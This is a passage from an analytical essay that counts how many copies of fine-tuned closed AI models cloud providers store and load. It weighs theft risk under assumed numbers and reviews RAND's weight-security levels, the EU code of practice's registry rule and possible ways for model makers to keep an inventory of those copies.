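The same episode counts against the argument when the stored file is a complete copy. Unit 42 got in through a part of the platform where customers deploy their own software. Google kept tuned results in storage that could be reached from there, and nothing in the research suggests that the base models were in it. If Google had saved merged models in that storage, the researchers would have obtained a closed model. "The same cloud" covers many accounts with different rules, and a thief needs to break into only the least protected account that holds a complete set of weights.

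On Amazon, only the Bedrock team operates the accounts that hold the base models, but a customer's role must be able to read the escrow bucket that holds its complete copy of Nova before Bedrock can import that copy. AWS presumably has a further control that stops the role from copying the files elsewhere, but it doesn't appear to have published one. A criminal who took over an administrator's account at the insurer would have no permissions in Bedrock's own accounts, but would have some on the escrow bucket. Whether those permissions were enough to get the weights out would depend on how well Amazon had configured the bucket.

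The objection also leaves out the customer. A thief looking for claimants' diagnoses would target the tuned copy, because Amazon's original Nova was not trained on the insurer's emails.

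## How many extra copies this makes

A model maker deciding whether to let a cloud provider offer tuning would want to know how many extra copies of its model this would create. That depends on what the provider saves after each job as well as on the number of tuned models. A provider with 10,000 tuned models could hold no extra copies of the maker's model or 31,000.

### Three different counts

Any of these numbers can pass for "the number of copies":

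- stored complete copies, such as the files of a full-rank or merged Nova
- stored adapters
- loaded complete copies, which are whole sets of weights in the memory of chips that answer requests or train models

The maker's security team should watch stored complete copies most closely, because each is a working model that can stay in storage for years after the customer has forgotten it.

A loaded copy would also give a thief a working model, but the thief has to get into a running machine, and the copy disappears when the machine shuts down. The provider already needs some loaded copies for customers who don't fine-tune, so fine-tuning adds only the copies beyond those.

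Stored adapters matter mostly to customers, because they contain what the model learned from the customers' examples. If the provider stores only the adapters, a high count is fairly reassuring for the model's maker, because none of those jobs left behind a complete copy of the model.

### A worked count

Every number in this example is assumed. A provider holds 10,000 tuned models and keeps three checkpoints of each, including the final one. Customers used full-rank training for 2% of the models and LoRA for the rest. They copied the final weights of one model in ten to a second region.

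The 200 full-rank models have 600 checkpoints, and 20 of them have a copy elsewhere, which makes 620 stored complete copies. The 9,800 LoRA models have 29,400 checkpoints and 980 copies elsewhere, which makes 30,380 stored adapters. With $N$ models, $c$ checkpoints each, a full-rank share $f$ and a share $s$ copied to a second region,

$$\text{complete copies} = N f (c+s) \qquad \text{adapters} = N(1-f)(c+s)$$

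The complete copies are 2% of the files but take up most of the space. If the base model is the 20-billion-weight model from the earlier example, a complete copy takes up 40 gigabytes and an adapter 400 megabytes, so the 620 complete copies take up about 25 terabytes and the 30,380 adapters about 12.

The formula assumes that the provider saves only an adapter after a LoRA job. The table varies that assumption along with the full-rank share.

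| Full-rank share | What the provider saves after a LoRA job | Stored adapters | Stored complete copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Adapters only | 31,000 | 0 |
| 2% | Adapters only | 30,380 | 620 |
| 10% | Adapters only | 27,900 | 3,100 |
| 2% | Adapters, plus a merged copy of the final version | 30,380 | 11,400 |
| 2% | Adapters, plus a merged copy of every version | 30,380 | 31,000 |

Raising the full-rank share from 2% to 10% multiplies the number of complete copies by five. Saving a merged copy next to every adapter multiplies it by 50. The full-rank share then no longer matters, because every version has a complete copy. Keeping only the final checkpoint has a smaller effect, cutting the 620 to 220.

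Amazon saves a merged model after LoRA jobs for Nova on SageMaker, so that part of its platform is closer to the bottom of the table. Google and Microsoft probably don't let customers choose full-rank training for most closed models, so the number of complete copies they store depends almost entirely on whether they merge LoRA adapters into the base model. Neither company has published whether it does.

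Storage costs give a provider a reason not to merge. In the example, saving every merged copy would take about 34 times as much storage. That reason is weaker for Nova, because customers pay for the storage.

### Loaded copies

The number of loaded copies depends on how the provider serves the models. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 tuned models are in use at once, 40 of them full-rank, and each needs only one machine's worth of capacity.

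If the provider merges every adapter before loading it, the machines hold 2,000 complete copies. If 100 adapters can share one loaded base model, they hold 60, made up of 20 base models and one copy of each full-rank model. Some of those 20 may be running anyway for customers who use the untuned model, so the number of extra copies could be as low as 40.

Raising the full-rank share from 2% to 10% increases the number of loaded copies from 60 to 218 under shared serving, but leaves it at 2,000 under merged serving.

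Training adds few loaded copies. If the 10,000 jobs ran evenly over a year and each held one complete copy in memory for three hours, an average of 3.4 copies would be loaded at any moment. Large jobs may hold several copies at once.

The number of extra complete copies on disk can differ from the number in memory. A provider could store only adapters and merge them when it loads them, which would leave thousands of extra complete copies in memory and none on disk. By contrast, when a customer tunes Nova with LoRA on SageMaker and runs it on demand in Bedrock, the escrow bucket holds a complete copy that the running service doesn't use.

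### Counting places as well as files

A provider that keeps 620 complete copies in one well-guarded store has less to defend than one that keeps them in 220 buckets with different permissions. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, lists extra copies with weaker protection, such as training checkpoints left over by accident, among the ways attackers could reach a model. Its examples of actual breaches come from outside AI. In one, attackers found a backup of Uber's user database in a less secure environment.

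Suppose each tuned model has its own bucket, each second-region copy has another, and an intruder has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of getting into any one of them. The chance of at least one theft from $n$ buckets is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^n$$

The full-rank models in the example occupy 220 buckets, which gives a 2.2% chance a year. If the provider also saved merged copies of the LoRA models, complete copies would be in 11,000 buckets and the chance would be 67% a year.

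The weakest assumption in this calculation is that break-ins are independent. All the buckets run on the same provider's software, so one mistake could open every bucket at once. If a break-in always opened all of them, the chance would stay at 1 in 10,000 however many there were. The ModeLeak attack on Vertex AI was between these two cases, because the stolen identity could read every model deployed from one customer project. The risk from extra copies therefore depends on how much the permissions differ between places, as well as on the number of copies.

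### Published figures

Amazon, Google and Microsoft don't appear to have published how many tuned closed models they hold. The nearest figure comes from Microsoft, which said it had hundreds of existing customers when it extended tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. If that meant 500 customers with five models each, Azure would hold 2,500 tuned versions of those two models. This guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because some customers may have tuned a single model while others run a job every night.

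A figure for jobs completed wouldn't show how many copies exist either, because it leaves out deletions. If customers create 10,000 tuned models a year and delete half of all their tuned models at the end of each year, the stock settles at 10,000. If they delete only a tenth, it grows towards 90,000. Azure customers have little reason to delete theirs, since Microsoft stores tuned models for free.

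Each provider could count the extra copies from its own records. Amazon bills customers for the escrow buckets, and Microsoft and Google need a record of every tuned model in order to deploy it. Customers can see only their own models, and an outside model developer such as Anthropic would have to ask the provider for the count.

OpenAI can count the tuned models on its own service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* set 23 October 2026 as the end date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini, Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, but it doesn't mention deleting them. OpenAI also offers some customers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, so it evidently keeps the weights of some retired models. A count of the models customers can use would therefore miss some that OpenAI still stores.

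A regulator may be able to get figures that the public can't. The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, which include requests for information, start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### How close the copies are to the frontier

Most tuned models come from small or older base models, which lowers the stakes, but how much depends on what "frontier" means. RAND defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models "at the time of their development". By that definition, GPT-4.1 nano was never a frontier model. GPT-5 probably was when OpenAI released it in August 2025, and if so, it still counts as one despite newer models.

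Customers could tune at least one model that was clearly among the most advanced. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with part of the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code that covers the most advanced models, with a statement by the experts who led the drafting. In 2025 they named Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus as examples of such models. Google still offered tuning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in December 2025.

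OpenAI has been more restrictive on its own service. According to an April 2026 reply in *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the public documentation listed no GPT-5 model as open to fine-tuning. A customer in another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, said the available models were GPT-4.1 variants for supervised training and o4-mini for reinforcement training.

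Azure goes further by letting approved customers tune GPT-5, the strongest OpenAI model known to be tunable there. Microsoft hasn't confirmed that it uses LoRA for this training, so each job could leave either an adapter or a complete copy of the model. If each job leaves only an adapter, Azure's tuning service might add no stored complete copies of GPT-5.

RAND notes that a thief might infer a model's architecture, the arrangement of its parts, from the structure of its weights. If a maker uses the same design in its small and large models, someone who stole the small one would learn part of the large one's design but wouldn't have the large model's abilities.

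### RAND's advice on limiting copies

Much of the later guidance comes from RAND's 2024 report. The report draws on interviews with more than 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and describes five security levels. SL1 is meant to stop amateurs, and SL5 is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

At SL2, which is meant to stop professional but opportunistic hackers, the organisation must either prevent copies that break its storage rules or regularly search its network for them. RAND considers it critical at this level to gather all copies into a few monitored systems, because many other controls depend on this.

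SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and its rules are much stricter. The organisation must keep weights in a few centrally managed places, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each copy of the full weights. The organisation must also record the copying and let no more than 20 people make copies.

These rules would be hard to reconcile with a tuning service that saves complete weights. If the 620 complete copies in the example all came from one year's jobs, the approvers would have to review about 12 a week. With merged copies of every version, they would have to review 85 a day. RAND allows them to approve a fixed number of copies in advance, so a provider could approve a year's worth at once, but then nobody would check each copy. A customer who starts a full-rank Nova job also causes Amazon to create a near-copy of Nova.

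RAND includes customer fine-tuning in its scope, as part of offering a model to the public through an interface, but doesn't explain whether a tuned version counts as a copy of the weights. It makes sense to count a full-rank or merged model as a copy, because a thief could use it much like the original.

Adapters are easier to exclude. RAND doubts that a small fraction of a model's weights, such as 1%, is useful enough to need protecting, though it warns that this could change. An adapter is about that size and contains none of the base model's weights, so there is even more reason to doubt that it needs protecting.

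However, adapters conflict with one of RAND's suggested controls. To stop researchers who run their own code from copying a model, RAND suggests limiting all output from the machine to less than 1% of the model's size per year. One 400-megabyte adapter from a 40-gigabyte model would use up that allowance. A tuning service would have to rely on RAND's other approach, in which users can reach the weights only through a few functions that a security team has reviewed. Managed tuning is already close to that, since the customer supplies examples and settings and receives a name for the tuned model.

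RAND also assumes that theft is easier to notice because frontier models take up terabytes. Tunable models are often much smaller. RAND advises defenders to assume that a thief needs only four bits per weight, which would reduce the 40-gigabyte model to 10 gigabytes. At RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, stealing a one-terabyte model would take 285 years, while stealing the 10-gigabyte version would take less than three.

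RAND's treatment of cloud providers is less clear. At SL3, no third-party service may access the weights, which read literally would rule out OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft. But RAND also allows storage in a cloud network reserved for sensitive data, and requires any supplier that could access the weights to have security comparable to the maker's. RAND probably means that a maker may use a cloud host it has vetted thoroughly. If so, the vetting should cover the host's records of copies.

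RAND's later work doesn't fill this gap. One follow-up applies the same five-level approach to algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model, and identifies 44 ways to steal them. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes buildings designed to SL5 that would run trained models and protect them from the most capable states. They would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would be a poor fit for a service that receives new adapters from customers every day.

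### The EU code's registry

The EU code has the most direct rule on recording copies. A company that signs its safety and security chapter commits to "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters across all devices and locations". The code's listed method is a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores them. It also calls for alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, encryption during storage and transport, and decryption only into memory that loses its data when the power goes off.

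A model deployed on Azure would be an exception to that last rule if a serving machine's disk also held a readable copy, which Microsoft's wording on encryption does not rule out.

The registry rule applies to "unreleased" parameters, a term the code doesn't define. It more likely means weights that the public can't download, because the security commitment lasts until the maker publishes the weights or securely deletes them. On that reading, retiring a model doesn't end the duty. Nova files left in escrow buckets after Amazon retired their base model would still need protection and a registry entry, if the model was covered in the first place. The term could also mean the parameters of models that aren't yet on sale, which would exclude every tuned version of GPT-4.1 or Nova.

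Several limits reduce how many tuned models the rule reaches:

- the chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", and its drafters expected about 5 to 15 companies to have any
- the obligations took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, so GPT-4.1, from April of that year, wasn't immediately covered, while GPT-5 came out five days after the start
- a model is exempt from the security commitment if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download
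- signing is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act

The exemption probably excludes most of the tuned copies. Downloadable models have improved a good deal since 2025, and the best of them are very likely better than GPT-4.1 nano or Nova Micro. They may be better than GPT-5 by now. The rationale for the exemption is that protecting a model does little for public safety if anyone can download a better one. That rationale doesn't cover the maker's commercial interest in keeping the weights secret, or the customer's interest in keeping claims emails from thieves.

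The code applies the exemption to each version of a model separately. A version of GPT-5 tuned to sort mail might therefore qualify before GPT-5 itself, since narrow tuning can make a model worse at everything else. A thief could restore some of the lost ability with more training, so a maker that exempted tuned versions based on their test scores could leave a nearly complete GPT-5 less protected than the original.

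The code's glossary counts versions "fine-tuned for different purposes" as versions of the same model, but it doesn't specify whether that includes versions tuned by customers. The code also refers to "downstream modifiers", companies that alter someone else's model, and the insurer might count as one. But it would be strange to make the insurer responsible for a registry of weights it has never held.

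### What the makers have promised

VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 post in which OpenAI wrote that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models outside the company and "our technology partner Microsoft". That statement sets no limit on the number of copies Microsoft could make and doesn't mention customers' tuned versions. It is three years old, so it may no longer describe OpenAI's partners.

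Model makers' published safety policies usually require stricter security for more capable models. RAND reviewed this approach in 2024, citing Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and found that such policies had not yet defined concrete plans for security. Both companies may have added detail since then. To cover the insurer's tuned model, a current policy would have to apply to weights in a cloud partner's accounts and to versions that customers have tuned. Even then, a policy based on capability would put most tunable models in its lower tiers, where security requirements are looser.

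The EU code may give regulators more detail than the public will see. Companies that sign it must describe their security measures to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and explain how far they align with guidance such as RAND's report. The companies publish only summaries, and only where necessary to manage the risk. They can remove sensitive details, which would likely include the number and location of stored copies.

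### Who could keep the inventory

Amazon can keep a registry for Nova, Google for Gemini and Microsoft for its MAI models, since each company made the model and runs the storage. This is harder for OpenAI's models on Azure, and for any tuned versions of Claude that Amazon still stores, because the model's maker has the strongest interest in a registry but only the cloud provider can see the files.

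The code's registry may be easier to maintain than it sounds, because it records devices and locations instead of individual files. OpenAI could perhaps meet the requirement with a list of the Azure regions and storage systems that hold its models, which Microsoft could supply without revealing anything about customers. The code also lets a company use a different measure if it achieves the same objective, so a contract requiring Microsoft to keep the registry might be enough.

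A more useful report would give the three counts for each base model by region and month, and the number of deletions. It wouldn't need customers' names. AWS keeps model makers out of Bedrock's accounts to protect customers' text, and monthly totals would not weaken that protection. Anthropic, for example, could see whether Amazon still held 50 complete copies of tuned Claude 3 Haiku or none.

The maker would still have to trust the provider's figures. An independent auditor could compare the reports with the storage systems, though an audit would only be accurate for the day it took place.

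In a stronger arrangement, the provider would encrypt each complete set of weights under a master key in the maker's own key service. Every load would then require a request to the maker, which could count the copies from its log. However, an outage at the maker would stop the provider from loading models, and the log would miss any copy that the provider saved under a different key. The provider could save such a copy because a training job has the unencrypted weights in memory when it writes its output.

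Confidential computing could narrow that gap. The processor runs a program in protected memory and produces cryptographic proof of which program is running. A key service releases the key only after checking that proof. If the approved training program could save complete weights only if they were encrypted with the maker's key, the provider's staff couldn't easily create an unrecorded copy. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step for protecting weights, though in mid-2024 RAND didn't yet consider it ready for production. The EU code asks for it "as appropriate". None of the three providers appears to have announced it for tuned closed models.

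The maker also needs the provider's cooperation after a theft. Under the EU code, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning that the model was involved. If someone stole a merged GPT-4.1 from Azure, OpenAI would probably have to learn of it from Microsoft, and its five days would start only then.
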